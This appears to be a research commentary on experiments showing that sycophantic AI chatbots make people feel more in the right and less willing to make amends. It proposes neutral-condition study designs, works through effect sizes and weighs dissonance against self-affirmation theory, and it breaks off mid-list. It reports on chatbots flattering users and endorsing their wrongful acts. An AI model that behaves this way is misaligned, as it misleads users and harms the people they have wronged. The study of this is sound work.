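Cheng and colleagues write that sycophantic AI increased people's conviction that they were right and reduced their willingness to make amends. Their data support this only relative to being told that one was wrong, so the difference could come from the affirmation or the criticism. If affirmation explains all of it, the chatbot harmed people by leaving them more self-righteous than they were before the conversation. If criticism explains all of it, the affirming chatbot left people as they were, and the experiment shows that a critical chatbot can make people more willing to apologise.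 Users of ordinary chatbots would then miss out on that benefit, which is a reason to build better chatbots, but they would not be made worse.

Asking participants for a rating before the chat as well as after would be an easy way to get part of the answer, because it would show which group's ratings changed. But writing down "6, mostly in the right" may commit people to that view and make them harder to influence. People may also change their rating after thinking about a quarrel for twenty minutes, even if they talk to nobody. A before-and-after rating therefore works best with a third group that has no chat.

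The researchers list the missing neutral condition among the paper's limitations and explain that participants often took "neutral" replies to be implicitly affirming. This is plausible. A user who asks whether it was wrong to pretend to be unemployed, and gets a calm overview of trust in relationships with no objection, may well take the reply as approval. Human coders also couldn't reliably tell implicit approval from neutrality when classifying replies, which fits this explanation. If neutral replies come across as mild approval, comparing them with affirming ones would understate the effect of affirmation.

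If a disapproving AI replaces the neutral one, the comparison may overstate the effect of affirmation instead of understating it.

### Building an AI that takes no side

The team behind *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, which includes Cheng and Lee, later tried to make neutral replies that are actually neutral. Their reasoning was that affirmation and challenge may each affect users, so measuring affirmation requires a comparison without either. A simple instruction was not enough, because language models already lean towards the user. They built the neutral AI in two stages:

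1. GPT-4o writes a reply under instructions that leave out any stance towards the user.
2. A second call to a language model edits the reply and removes whatever validating or affirming language is left.

The participant sees only the edited reply. In an invented example about the pretended unemployment, the first draft might read, "It makes sense that you wanted to be sure she loved you for yourself. She may feel betrayed, since you lied to her for two years." The edited version would read, "You wanted to know whether she loved you for yourself. She may feel betrayed, since you lied to her for two years."

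The researchers gave the affirming AI only one set of instructions, to agree with and support the user's views. They also built a challenging AI, which used the neutral AI's instructions plus a hidden exchange at the start of the conversation in which the user seems to ask the model to point out contradictions and flaws in their reasoning. All three AIs ran on the same version of GPT-4o and had the same instructions on tone and formatting, to minimize differences other than stance.

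To check the result, the researchers tested the AIs before the study, had a language model rate a sample of the real conversations, and asked participants how much their AI had validated and challenged them. The participants' ratings, which covered implicit as well as explicit validation, are the most important check for the problem that Cheng and colleagues ran into, because a reply can feel like approval without containing any approving words. A study of apologies could ask a more direct question, such as "Did the AI think you were in the right?", and treat the neutral AI as neutral only if the answers centre on "it took no side".

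Even a well-made neutral AI does more than withhold affirmation. This one presents several perspectives, so a user hears about the girlfriend's sense of betrayal, which an affirming AI may never mention. If users of the neutral AI are more willing to apologise, the reason could be that it didn't approve of the lie or that it brought up the girlfriend's feelings. To separate these explanations, researchers could add an AI that only asks questions, without approving of the lie or describing the other side. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest this interview style as a way to reduce the influence of sycophancy, and it could also serve as a second neutral comparison. Its questions would need care, since "How do you think she felt?" also directs the user to the girlfriend's perspective.

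Comparisons with the neutral AI have not yet established what caused the live-chat result. The three-week trial that used the neutral AI did not include self-perceived rightness or repair intention among its main outcomes. In a separate experiment by the same team, people blamed the other person no more after a single conversation with the affirming AI than after one with the neutral AI, but blaming someone else and excusing oneself are separate judgements.

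### What each comparison can reveal

Suppose a new live-chat experiment adds the neutral AI, and participants average 5 on rightness with both the affirming and the neutral version but 4 with the disapproving one. Criticism may have lowered the ratings and caused the whole difference, or participants may have taken the neutral replies as approval, as Cheng and colleagues found. A group that has no conversation can help distinguish these explanations. If its average is also 5, neither the affirming nor the neutral AI changed people's ratings. If its average is 4, talking to even the neutral AI made people feel more in the right.

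The no-conversation group needs a comparable task. In the three-week trial, people without an AI only filled in surveys at the beginning and end, while the others had twelve conversations about their own dilemmas. Any difference between the groups could come from the AI's replies or from spending hours putting personal problems into words. In a study of one quarrel, the no-conversation group could write about the quarrel for as long as the chats last, without getting a reply.

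Including a challenging AI alongside the neutral version would show whether gentle pushback makes people more willing to apologise than no pushback. A challenging AI questions the user's reasoning without saying the user is at fault, so it is milder than the disapproving AI in the live chat and closer to something a company might release. It cannot replace the neutral version, because a difference in results between an affirming and a challenging AI could have the same three explanations.

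An AI that adjusts its response to whether the participant was at fault would be harder to build but more informative for developers. Raters would first judge the participants' written accounts, and the AI would then support the participants they found not at fault and disagree with the others. Comparing this AI with an affirming one would show what users lose through *excessive* affirmation. A comparison with the disapproving AI can't show this, because that AI also criticises people who did nothing wrong.

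None of these groups covers what many people would do without a chatbot, which is ask a friend. Researchers could have every participant name a friend they would normally consult, then randomly assign half to discuss the quarrel with that friend and half to discuss it with a chatbot. This comparison couldn't isolate the effect of affirmation, because researchers couldn't control whether the friend knew the other person in the quarrel, asked awkward questions or loyally took the participant's side. But it would show whether turning to a chatbot instead of a friend changes how people treat those they have wronged. Telling participants that an AI's text came from a person, as in 2b, doesn't reproduce a friend's knowledge, questions or loyalty.

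Studies of decisions other than quarrels can use a more efficient design that compares each participant's responses across conditions, which removes much of the variation between people. Schwardmann gave each participant ten tasks and randomly varied whether a task came with no AI conversation, an ordinary chatbot or a more sycophantic one. The two chatbots had the same instructions, except that the more sycophantic one was also told to help participants feel confident in the way they were leaning. Because the ordinary chatbot imitated consumer products, the study could estimate both the effect of such products compared with no conversation and the effect of extra sycophancy. This design would be hard to use for apologies, since few people have ten unresolved quarrels of similar weight, and someone whom an AI has just criticised over one quarrel may see the next one differently.

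A study of quarrels therefore usually needs a separate group of people for each condition, and each added group makes the estimates less precise unless the study recruits more people. If the live-chat experiment had split its 800 participants among four conditions instead of two, the margin of error for a difference in repair intention would have been about 0.37 points instead of 0.27. If affirmation accounted for half of the 0.49-point effect, a four-condition experiment of that size would probably fail to detect it.

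## Working out how large the effect is

In the live-chat experiment, people who talked to the affirming AI scored 0.49 points lower on repair intention and 1.03 points higher on self-perceived rightness than people who talked to the disapproving one. Cohen's d, which measures a difference relative to how much people's answers vary, is about 0.26 for repair intention and 0.63 for rightness. The effect on repair intention is small and the effect on rightness is medium by the usual rule of thumb, in which 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

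### Getting Cohen's d from a confidence interval

Cheng and colleagues give their results in points on the scale, but the confidence intervals contain enough information to work out d. For repair intention, the steps are:

1. Find the standard error, which measures how much the estimated difference would vary if the researchers repeated the experiment many times. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors to each side of the estimate. The interval from −0.75 to −0.22 is 0.53 points wide, so the standard error is 0.53 ÷ 3.92, or 0.135.
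2. Find the standard deviation. The standard error of a difference between two groups equals the standard deviation times √(1/n₁ + 1/n₂), where n₁ and n₂ are the group sizes. With 400 people in each group the root is 0.0707, so the standard deviation is 0.135 ÷ 0.0707, or about 1.9.
3. Divide the difference by the standard deviation: 0.49 ÷ 1.9 is about 0.26.

For rightness, the interval from 0.81 to 1.26 gives a standard error of 0.115, a standard deviation of a little over 1.6 and a d of about 0.63. Dividing the ends of each interval by the standard deviation gives a plausible range for d of 0.12 to 0.39 for repair and 0.50 to 0.78 for rightness.

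The method assumes groups of equal size and ignores covariates, the other characteristics a regression can control for, but neither matters much here. A split of 380 and 420 would hardly change the result. In their preprint, Cheng and colleagues also report standard errors from a regression that controls for the kind of conflict. These are 0.133 for repair and 0.116 for rightness, which give a d of 0.26 for repair and 0.64 for rightness. The raw data are on Dryad, a public archive, so anyone who needs the exact standard deviations can calculate them.

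The same steps give a d of about 0.3 for each of the four ratings of the AI (quality, likelihood of returning, and the two kinds of trust). The affirming AI changed people's view of their own conduct about twice as much as it changed their view of the AI.

In plain odds, if one person is drawn at random from each group, the affirmed person has the lower repair intention about 57% of the time and the higher rightness rating about 67% of the time, counting ties as half. (For bell curves with the same spread, the formula is Φ(d/√2), where Φ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given value.)

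The effect can also be expressed as the share of people who score above the scale's midpoint, which means they lean towards making amends. If scores follow a bell curve with averages of 4.7 and 4.2 and a standard deviation of 1.9, that share would be about 64% of the criticised participants and 54% of the affirmed ones. This is a rough estimate, because scores that stop at 1 and 7 can't follow a bell curve exactly. By this estimate, about ten fewer people in every hundred leaned towards making amends with the affirming AI than with the disapproving one.

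### Why "10% less" and "25% more" mislead

News reports mostly used percentages. Michigan Public's *Sycophantic AI flatters and suggests you are not to blame* (2026), for example, reported that people who had talked to the affirming AI were 25% more convinced that they were right and 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the situation. The 10% compares two average scores (0.49 is about 10% of 4.7), but a listener could easily take it to mean that one person in ten gave up on apologising.

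Like the 25%, this figure depends on the scale starting at 1, and a scale from 0 to 6 would turn the drop into 13%. Researchers could also have scored unwillingness to make amends instead of willingness, which makes the percentage larger again:

| Scoring of the same answers | After criticism | After affirmation | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Willingness, 1 to 7 | 4.7 | 4.2 | −10% |
| Willingness, 0 to 6 | 3.7 | 3.2 | −13% |
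| Unwillingness, 1 to 7 | 3.3 | 3.8 | +15% |
| Unwillingness, 0 to 6 | 2.3 | 2.8 | +21% |

The percentages in the table use the more exact difference of 0.49, and the size of d is 0.26 in every row. Dividing the difference by the length of the scale gives a percentage that doesn't depend on how the scale is numbered, because the length is always 6 points. By this measure, affirmation rather than criticism moved repair intention by 8% of the scale and rightness by 17%.

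### Imagined dilemmas and real conflicts

The experiments with imagined dilemmas produced much larger effects. Each had four groups of about 200 people, and the published intervals are for the difference between only two of those groups, so the second step of the calculation should use 200 people per group. Using 400 would make d too small by almost a third.

| Experiment | Outcome | Difference in points | Standard deviation | d | Odds for a random pair |
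|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2a, imagined | Rightness | +2.07 | 1.6 | 1.27 | 82% |
| 2b, imagined | Rightness | +1.55 | 1.7 | 0.91 | 74% |
| Live chat | Rightness | +1.03 | 1.6 | 0.63 | 67% |
| 2a, imagined | Repair intention | −1.34 | 1.6 | 0.85 | 73% |
| 2b, imagined | Repair intention | −1.04 | 1.7 | 0.63 | 67% |
| Live chat | Repair intention | −0.49 | 1.9 | 0.26 | 57% |

The messages that participants wrote in the imagined dilemmas fit this pattern. An apology or admission of fault appeared in 75% of messages in one group and 50% in the other, which gives odds of 3 to 1 and 1 to 1. The odds ratio is therefore 3. Multiplying its natural logarithm by 0.55, a standard conversion, gives a d of about 0.6, close to the repair result in 2b.

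The effect size d is smaller for real conflicts than for imagined ones mostly because the AI moved people by fewer points in the live chat. Part of the gap also comes from the spread of the scores. People brought very different quarrels to the live chat, so their repair scores varied more, and a larger standard deviation makes d smaller. But even with a standard deviation of 1.6, the live-chat d would be only 0.31.

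The effect was probably smaller in the live chat because people who have been through a quarrel remember details that the AI never hears, and they have often made up their minds already. Someone who has just read a story about a pregnancy announcement has no settled opinion about it, and the AI's reply is the only other view they see. In the imagined dilemmas, the disapproving AI could also use the arguments of a Reddit commenter who had persuaded a whole forum, but in the live chat it had to build its case from the participant's own account. The live chat lasted eight turns and the imagined dilemmas involved a single reply, so the smaller effect isn't due to less exposure.

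The live-chat figures are the best ones to use, because people who ask a chatbot about a quarrel are usually involved in it. Even a d of 0.26 for repair probably overstates both the effect of affirmation alone and the effect on actual amends. The figure compares affirmation with disapproval, so if half of the difference came from the criticism, the effect of affirmation alone would be 0.13. It also measures intention. In the pooled experiments on intention and behaviour, behaviour changed by a little over half as much as intention, which would reduce 0.26 to about 0.14 for actual amends. Applying both reductions leaves about 0.07, or odds of 52%. Nobody has tested either assumption for apologies, but together they show how small the effect of affirmation on actual amends might be.

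### How good the estimate is

The statistics are the strongest part of the evidence. Cheng and colleagues preregistered the comparisons for rightness and repair, and corrected for testing several outcomes with the Benjamini–Hochberg method, which limits the expected share of false positives among significant results. The repair result would remain significant under a much stricter correction. It lies 3.6 standard errors from zero, which would happen by chance about three times in 10,000, and multiplying that probability by the six outcomes gives about two in a thousand. The team also reanalysed the ratings without assuming that the step from 3 to 4 is the same size as the step from 6 to 7, and reached the same conclusions.

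The researchers recruited 800 people to detect a d of 0.1 or more, but 400 per group gives only about a 29% chance of detecting a true effect of that size. The sample was large enough for the effect they found, since the chance is about 95% if the true d is 0.26. Small experiments tend to produce inflated estimates, because only overestimates reach significance when an effect is hard to detect, but that is unlikely to have happened here.

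The rightness rating comes from one question, so it contains a good deal of noise from things like a misread scale or a passing mood. Noise widens the standard deviation, which shrinks d. If 70% of the variation in the answers reflected real differences between people, d for rightness would be about 0.76 without the noise, instead of 0.63. The repair score averages three questions, which reduces the noise but doesn't remove it. But participants who simply repeat the AI's verdict make d too large, because they push the two groups apart.

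The timing also makes a large effect more likely. Participants answered right after the chat and a short written reflection, before they could sleep on it, talk to a friend or hear from the other person. The estimate therefore describes their judgement when the AI's influence should be strongest.

Some participants may have guessed the purpose of the study and answered to suit it. People can recognise a flattering chatbot. In *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), people rated chatbots designed to be highly sycophantic as far more sycophantic than less sycophantic ones (d = 2.32), which means that a randomly chosen rating of the first kind would be higher than one of the second about 95% of the time. Each participant in the live chat met only one AI and had nothing to compare it with, but eight turns of steady approval or disapproval could still have revealed the purpose. Few participants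 seem to have become suspicious of the affirming AI. In their written reflections, 7% of the people who had used it volunteered that it was objective or unbiased, compared with 8% of those who had used the disapproving one.

The warning-label experiment offers a better check, because Ibrahim and colleagues explicitly told some participants that the chatbot might validate them even when they were wrong. Compared with no label, the warning changed rightness by d = −0.08 and repair intention by d = 0.06, and neither differed reliably from zero. If people who receive an explicit warning answer much as others do, a vague suspicion probably doesn't distort the affirmed group's answers much either. Nobody has run a similar check on people who talked to the disapproving AI, and they may have had more reason to give the expected answers, since conceding a point after eight rounds of criticism is an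 easy way to be polite.

The participants were all English-speaking Americans recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. In the live chat, their average age was about 36, and 619 of the 800 described themselves as white. Random assignment makes the comparison between the two AIs fair for these people, but it can't show that the effect is the same size in other countries, where people may expect apologies in different situations. Because of the screening, the result also applies only to people who could recall a fairly minor conflict of one of four kinds. An AI's opinion might count for less in a serious conflict, such as one over an affair.

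### Looking for independent replications

The same research group ran all three experiments. Its members also took part in the two large follow-up studies, neither of which repeats the original comparison. The warning-label experiment, with 2,610 people, had no group without an affirming AI. For that experiment, the researchers chose a d of 0.15 in advance as the smallest effect they would care about. The live-chat estimate for repair is larger than that, but its interval extends slightly below it, to 0.12.

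By early December 2026, no independent team appears to have published a replication that measures how far people believe they were in the right and whether they intend to make amends. The closest experiment used a similar task but measured other outcomes. Lee (2026), in the Korean-language article *맞장구치는 AI를 고르는 건 사람이다*, describes how Hall and Hart had 438 people discuss a relationship problem of their own with a validating chatbot, a challenging one or an ordinary one. Those given the validating chatbot liked it more, enjoyed the conversation more and were keener to use it again, while those given the challenging one felt they had learned more and wrote longer answers. This result, from outside the original group, supports the finding that people prefer a chatbot that agrees with them, but it provides no estimate of the effect on apologies.

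Other researchers have tested whether affirmation raises people's opinion of themselves in general. PsyPost's *sycophantic chatbots inflate peoples perceptions that they are better than average* describes experiments in which people discussed political issues such as gun control with a validating or challenging chatbot, or talked about cats and dogs with a control chatbot. It reports that the validating chatbot made people rate themselves further above average. In the three-week trial, *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, however, the affirming AI raised such ratings by only 0.06 standard deviations compared with the neutral AI, which could easily be chance. The two results don't directly contradict each other, because their topics and comparisons differed, but they give little reason to treat the live-chat figures as settled.

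### How the effect compares with other one-off advice

A d of 0.26 is modest compared with the effects of deliberate attempts to change people's minds. Webb and Sheeran pooled experiments that shifted intentions by more than twice as much on average, but they included only treatments that had succeeded in changing intentions, which makes this a demanding comparison.

Other experiments with single AI chats are a closer comparison. In one that accompanied the three-week trial, 592 people discussed a personal situation with either the affirming or the neutral AI. The affirming AI made them expect that a friend, relative or partner would take more effort to understand them (d = 0.18), and feel more strongly that they had already talked about the situation enough (d = 0.26). These effects are about as large as the one on repair intention, even though the comparison AI took no side. Affirmation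 on its own can therefore produce effects of this size, at least on how people feel about talking to others.

The best benchmark from an independent team points in the other direction. Schwardmann and John Conlon had 1,500 people make decisions such as how to invest or how much money to give away, and noted which way each person leaned beforehand. Although the ordinary chatbot mostly offered arguments for the user's own side, talking to it brought people who leaned opposite ways 0.22 standard deviations closer together than having no chat. A more sycophantic version weakened this convergence but did not push people measurably further apart than no chat did. Of the 249 researchers the pair asked for a prediction, 82% expected the ordinary chatbot to drive people apart.

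The investing experiment shows that a chatbot can flatter people and still leave them less attached to their first inclination than they would have been without it. Judging one's own behaviour is different, because a chatbot has fewer facts to supply and people have more reason to want a particular answer. Even so, an affirming chatbot might mention the girlfriend's side of the story often enough to offset some of its approval. In the live chat, though, the affirming AI raised the other person's perspective in fewer than one in ten of its replies.

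## Testing whether validation works through cognitive dissonance

Tom's friend Dana tells him in confidence that she has lost her job, and he repeats it over dinner to two people they both know. Dana finds out and stops answering his messages. Tom thinks of himself as a loyal friend, so what he did conflicts with his view of himself. Psychologists call the discomfort this causes cognitive dissonance. Tom can relieve it by making amends to Dana or by deciding that telling the others was fine. If a chatbot says it was reasonable to tell them because they were worried about Dana, he has a ready-made justification and may no longer feel much need to apologise.

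Dissonance could explain why people in the live-chat experiment felt more in the right and less obliged to make amends after talking to the affirming AI. But the evidence for dissonance theory has weakened, and a rival theory implies that some kinds of reassurance make people more willing to admit fault. The two theories' predictions differ most when a chatbot affirms the user as a person without defending what the user did.

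### From discomfort to self-justification

For approval to work through dissonance, four things have to happen:

1. Tom notices that what he did conflicts with his idea of himself as a loyal friend.
2. The conflict makes him uncomfortable.
3. The chatbot's approval changes his view of the act, so that it no longer conflicts with seeing himself as good, and the discomfort fades. This is self-justification.
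4. Because he feels less discomfort, he is less inclined to apologise.

The last step assumes that justification can replace amends. In studies of 269 and 208 people, Carpenter and colleagues linked making amends with greater self-forgiveness, so apologising itself seems to bring relief. But Tom may also want to apologise because he misses Dana, and a chatbot's approval wouldn't remove that reason.

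Leon Festinger proposed dissonance theory in 1957. Two years later, Festinger and Carlsmith (1959), in *Cognitive Consequences of Forced Compliance*, gave a rough formula for the strength of the conflict. If D stands for all the thoughts that clash with the act and C for all those that fit with it, dissonance depends on

D ÷ (D + C)

D and C have no units, but invented numbers show how approval could lower the ratio. Suppose Tom's knowledge that he broke a confidence adds 4 to D, and a vague feeling that the others ought to know adds 1 to C. The ratio D ÷ (D + C) is then 4 ÷ 5, or 0.8. If the chatbot supplies reasons that add another 3 to C, the ratio falls to 4 ÷ 8, or 0.5, although Tom has done nothing for Dana. An excuse such as "you were exhausted that evening" would also add to C, perhaps without changing self-perceived rightness, so researchers have to measure discomfort as well.

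### The dull task and the one-dollar lie

Festinger and Carlsmith had 71 male students at Stanford spend half an hour loading spools onto a tray and unloading them, then another half hour turning 48 pegs a quarter turn at a time. They then offered some students either $1 or $20 to tell the next participant, a woman who secretly worked for the researchers, that the tasks were fun. They did not ask the control group to do this. Afterwards, an interviewer who didn't know each student's group asked him to rate how enjoyable the tasks had been, from −5 to +5.

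The control group's average rating was −0.45, compared with −0.05 for students who had lied for $20 and +1.35 for those who had lied for $1. Festinger and Carlsmith argued that $20 was a good reason to lie and $1 was not, so the students paid $1 reduced the conflict by coming to believe what they had said.

These averages come from only 20 students per group. The researchers also excluded 11 students, seven of them from the $1 group. Two of those seven had told the woman that the tasks were really boring. They were probably among the students least likely to convince themselves that they had enjoyed the tasks, so excluding them may have raised the $1 average.

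Festinger's account concerns any two thoughts that don't fit together. His former student, the psychologist Elliot Aronson, argued that dissonance is strongest when people act against their idea of themselves. On his account, the students were troubled because they thought of themselves as honest and had just misled someone. Someone content to be a gossip would feel little dissonance about telling Dana's secret.

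Aronson's version fits quarrels better, because hurting a friend often conflicts with a person's flattering self-image and rarely with their other opinions. Leunissen, Schumann and Sedikides (2021) note that wrongdoing can threaten people's view of themselves as moral, competent or kind, and that wrongdoers recalling an offence deny its bad consequences more often than victims do. Self-justification would produce that pattern, but so would ignorance, since wrongdoers often don't see the consequences.

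### What thirty-nine laboratories found

The spool experiment led to a standard method called induced compliance, in which researchers get people to say or write something they disagree with and then check whether their opinions have changed. *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance* (Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues, 2024) repeated it with 4,898 students at 39 laboratories in 19 countries. Most of the laboratories had students write arguments for raising tuition fees, supposedly for a university committee. Some students were first told that writing was completely up to them, while others were just told to write. A third group was also told they could refuse, but their task was to suggest other topics for the committee to look into.

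Students who could have refused can't blame the experimenter for what they wrote. They should therefore feel more dissonance and change their opinions more than students who were told to write.

| Group | Felt free to refuse (1–9) | Support for the policy afterwards (1–9) | Change since before the session | Felt conflicted (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Argued for the policy, free to refuse | 6.50 | 2.60 | +1.00 | 2.61 |
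| Argued for the policy, told to write | 4.44 | 2.66 | +0.97 | 2.66 |
| Wrote about other topics, free to refuse | 6.91 | 2.14 | +0.47 | 1.89 |

The reminder made students feel freer but had no detectable effect on their opinions (d = −0.03, interval −0.10 to 0.04). The 1983 experiment that the replication was based on had found a d of 2.40 with ten people per group.

Students who argued for the policy ended up slightly more in favour of it than students who wrote about other topics (d = 0.26), and they felt more conflicted and uncomfortable while writing. This fits Festinger's original idea that inconsistency alone creates dissonance. It also fits the simpler explanation that people who spend five minutes thinking of good arguments find some of them convincing. Participants in the live chat may have persuaded themselves in the same way, since they spent up to eight turns giving their own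 side of the quarrel.

Vaidis and colleagues also tested whether discomfort explained the change of opinion. If it did, the gap between students who had argued for the policy and those who had written about other topics should shrink once the analysis accounted for discomfort. Instead, the gap grew from 0.46 to 0.51 points, and to 0.63 when they used the rating of inner conflict. Among students who had freely chosen to argue for the policy, those who felt most uncomfortable supported it least. This may be because the students rated their discomfort only at the end. Those who had already changed their minds may have felt better by then and remembered the writing as less unpleasant.

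The third group's opinions shifted too, by almost half a point, even with no arguments for the policy. Without that group for comparison, the before-and-after ratings would have made the essay's effect look twice as large as it was.

### What defenders of the theory reply

Defenders of dissonance theory object that the students told to write still felt fairly free, with an average of 4.44, close to the middle of the scale. If they felt dissonance too, the two groups should look alike. Sleegers, van Leeuwen and colleagues (2024) answer in *When Replication Fails* that nine earlier studies reported even more perceived freedom in their low-choice groups and still counted as support for the theory.

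Another group of defenders reanalysed the data using how free each student felt, regardless of the instructions. Students who had argued for the policy changed their opinions more if they had felt freer, as the theory predicts. But that feeling was not randomly assigned, and Sleegers and colleagues point out that students with strong opinions may have felt less free to write against them and also been less likely to change them. They add that dissonance theory doesn't explain why the relationship was reversed among students who wrote about other topics.

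Their most damaging evidence is a table of about 100 earlier induced-compliance studies, none of which averaged more than 70 people per group. Many had around ten per group, and a study that small would detect a true effect of d = 0.26 less than 10% of the time. The literature reports many large effects from such small groups, so it probably leaves out many failed studies.

The replication doesn't refute dissonance theory, as Sleegers and colleagues themselves say. It also tested something quite different from hurting a friend, because writing in favour of higher fees has no particular victim and the students had nobody to apologise to. But induced compliance was the main method for testing the theory, so a researcher can no longer treat dissonance as an established mechanism and assume it explains the chatbot results.

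Sleegers and colleagues also warn that the theory can become impossible to refute, because people can reduce dissonance in so many ways. They can change their opinion, decide that the matter is trivial or blame their discomfort on something else. This is a serious problem for research on apologies, because dissonance could explain both Tom apologising to make amends and Tom justifying himself instead. Researchers need to state in advance which outcome they expect after each reply.

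### Why reassurance might make apologies easier

According to self-affirmation theory, which the psychologist Claude Steele proposed in 1988, people mainly want to see themselves as good and capable overall, and they can tolerate a particular failing if their worth is secure in some other respect. If so, Tom might find it easier to admit that he betrayed Dana's trust after being reminded of something else he values about himself, because one betrayal would no longer seem to decide what kind of person he is.

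Schumann (2014), in *An affirmed self and a better apology*, tested this on apologies. In two experiments, she randomly assigned participants either to reflect on a value important to them or to do a control task. Observers scored what participants would say to someone they had wronged, and those who had reflected on a value gave fuller and less defensive apologies. In the second experiment, the exercise worked whether it came before or after people recalled the offence, and a better mood did not explain the result. The timing matters for chatbots because they can affirm users only after hearing what the users did.

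Schumann's participants reflected on their own values, which is different from receiving praise. Tom might dismiss a chatbot's compliments as flattery, or take them as permission to do less for Dana, an effect called moral licensing. Nobody checked whether Schumann's participants delivered their apologies.

Self-affirmation can also backfire. In a 1997 experiment by Blanton and colleagues, with only about 15 people per group, affirming people on the very standard they had just violated made them change their attitudes more, apparently because the contrast made the violation seem worse. *Stabilising Generative Models of Attitude Change* (2026) reports a similar pattern in computer-simulated participants. Affirming their personal values at first increased attitude change, and it had the intended effect only after the researchers adjusted the simulated situations to keep other values from interfering.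 A simulation that needs such adjustments is weak evidence about humans, but it suggests that the choice of value matters. If so, telling Tom "you're such a loyal friend" could make him more defensive, and talking about his music would be safer.

### Feeling understood

Feeling understood may also reduce the need to defend oneself. Harry Reis and colleagues tested this in three experiments and a diary study, which Reis describes in Science Trends' *The Interpersonal Side Of Intellectual Humility*. Intellectual humility means recognising the limits of one's knowledge and accepting that one may be wrong.

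To change how understood and valued participants felt, the researchers had them write about a time when someone close had been responsive or unresponsive, or list either two or ten kind things their partner had done in the past week. Two are easy to think of, but most people struggle to find ten and start to wonder whether their partner cares. Participants who felt more valued rated themselves above average by a smaller margin on 23 traits. They also claimed less credit for 26 household chores and were less likely to say they had known an answer all along. In the diary study, students described themselves as more open to opposing views on days when they felt understood.

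Like the live chat, these experiments lack a neutral condition. They compare feeling valued with feeling neglected, so the difference could arise because feeling understood makes people humble or because feeling neglected makes them boastful. If neglect explains the difference, a chatbot that sympathises with a user who already feels understood might change nothing. In the three-week trial, the affirming AI had no detectable effect on intellectual humility.

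Research on listening comes closer to what a chatbot does. In four laboratory experiments published in 2017, Guy Itzchakov, Avraham Kluger and Dotan Castro varied how well people felt listened to while they talked about their attitudes. People who had an empathic, non-judgmental listener became more aware of contradictions in their attitudes and better able to tolerate them. The researchers proposed that good listening makes speakers less anxious and therefore less defensive. If Tom could similarly tolerate the contradiction between being a loyal friend and having told Dana's secret, he would have less need to explain it away.

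Criticism without such support may fail. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, some early attempts to show people their intellectual limitations seem to have made them more defensive, whereas pointing out their mistakes may work if they can also affirm that it is all right to be wrong. But criticism doesn't always need elaborate reassurance. One young man interviewed for *I Talked to an AI Chatbot, So What's Next?* (2026) accepted a chatbot's judgement that he had crossed a line in an argument, and concluded he had to apologise. At other times, the AI's agreement made him more certain of his own side.

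### Three replies to Tom

Suppose Tom writes to a chatbot:

> Dana told me in confidence that she'd lost her job. I told two of our friends over dinner, and now she won't answer my messages. Was that wrong?

The chatbot knows from an earlier conversation that he plays the cello. Here are three possible replies, which differ only in the middle sentence:

> **Affirming the feeling.** You told your friends something Dana had shared in confidence. It's understandable that her silence hurts. What has been on your mind since then?

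> **Affirming the person.** You told your friends something Dana had shared in confidence. The years you've put into the cello are a real achievement. What has been on your mind since then?

> **Affirming the act.** You told your friends something Dana had shared in confidence. Telling them was a reasonable thing to do. What has been on your mind since then?

The remark about the cello is awkward here, but the chatbot could bring it in more naturally over a longer conversation. The table compares each reply with a neutral version that leaves out the middle sentence.

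| What the reply affirms | Dissonance theory, in Aronson's version | Self-affirmation theory and the research on feeling understood |
|---|---|---|
| Tom's feeling | Little change, because his act still conflicts with his self-image | Less defensiveness, so lower self-perceived rightness and more repair |
| Tom as a person | Little change, or more conflict if he now thinks better of himself | Less defensiveness, so lower self-perceived rightness and more repair |
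| Tom's act | Less discomfort, higher self-perceived rightness and less repair | Higher self-perceived rightness and less repair, because he no longer sees a fault to admit |

Both theories predict that affirming the act makes Tom less likely to apologise, so the live-chat result cannot decide between them, but the other two replies can. If praise for his cello playing makes Tom more willing to apologise, that supports self-affirmation theory. If it makes him insist more strongly that he was right, that supports Aronson's version, in which thinking better of himself makes the betrayal harder to accept.

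Under either theory, the reply a chatbot should avoid is approval of the act, unless Tom was right to share the secret.

### What the chatbot experiments can already tell us

No published AI experiment appears to have compared these three kinds of reply or tested whether discomfort explains the effect on repair. Cheng and colleagues did not measure discomfort at any point in the live chat.

The instructions for the two live-chat AIs still provide some evidence, because both versions had to acknowledge the user's feelings when appropriate. Unless GPT-4o sympathised more often in one version, the difference in repair must come from the judgement of the act, as both theories predict.

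The replies in the imagined dilemmas separate judgements of the act from judgements of the person less clearly. The friendly affirming reply about the pregnancy said that participants' handling of the news "shows a lot of empathy on your part", which praises the person as well as the act. The machine-like disapproving reply suggested that such insensitivity might be why the sister-in-law wasn't close to the family. Participants could therefore have been responding to a judgement of their character.

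Dissonance also doesn't easily explain the results from the imagined dilemmas. Participants had not hurt anyone themselves, so they had little reason to feel dissonance, yet approval affected their ratings more than it did in the live chat. They may simply have taken the AI's verdict as advice about who was right. Persuasion of this kind is enough to produce a large effect, and it may also explain the smaller effect in the live chat.

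These experiments also give little support to self-affirmation theory. The reassurance in the friendly disapproving reply should have made an apology easier, but it raised repair intention by only 0.12 points over the machine-like version, with an interval from −0.18 to 0.43. However, a line of encouragement is a weak affirmation, and people imagining someone else's offence have little need for affirmation.

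### An experiment to separate the explanations

To test the explanations, researchers could recruit people who have recently hurt someone and haven't yet made amends. They should not be hard to find, since Vazeou-Nieuwenhuis and Schumann cite a diary study in which people wronged others almost once a day. Before the chat, participants would describe what happened and rate how uncomfortable and conflicted they feel about it, using the two items from the multi-laboratory replication. They would also rate unrelated feelings, such as boredom or tiredness, so that researchers can distinguish relief about the act from a generally better mood.

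The chatbot needs some information about each participant to affirm them as a person. Asking participants to write about their values just before the chat would be a mistake, because Schumann used that exercise as her treatment, and everyone would start the chat already affirmed. It would be safer to ask for a list of interests a week earlier, among other background questions.

The researchers could then vary three features of the replies independently:

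- whether the AI acknowledges the user's feelings;
- whether it affirms something the user values outside the quarrel;
- whether it approves of the act, takes no position on it or disapproves.

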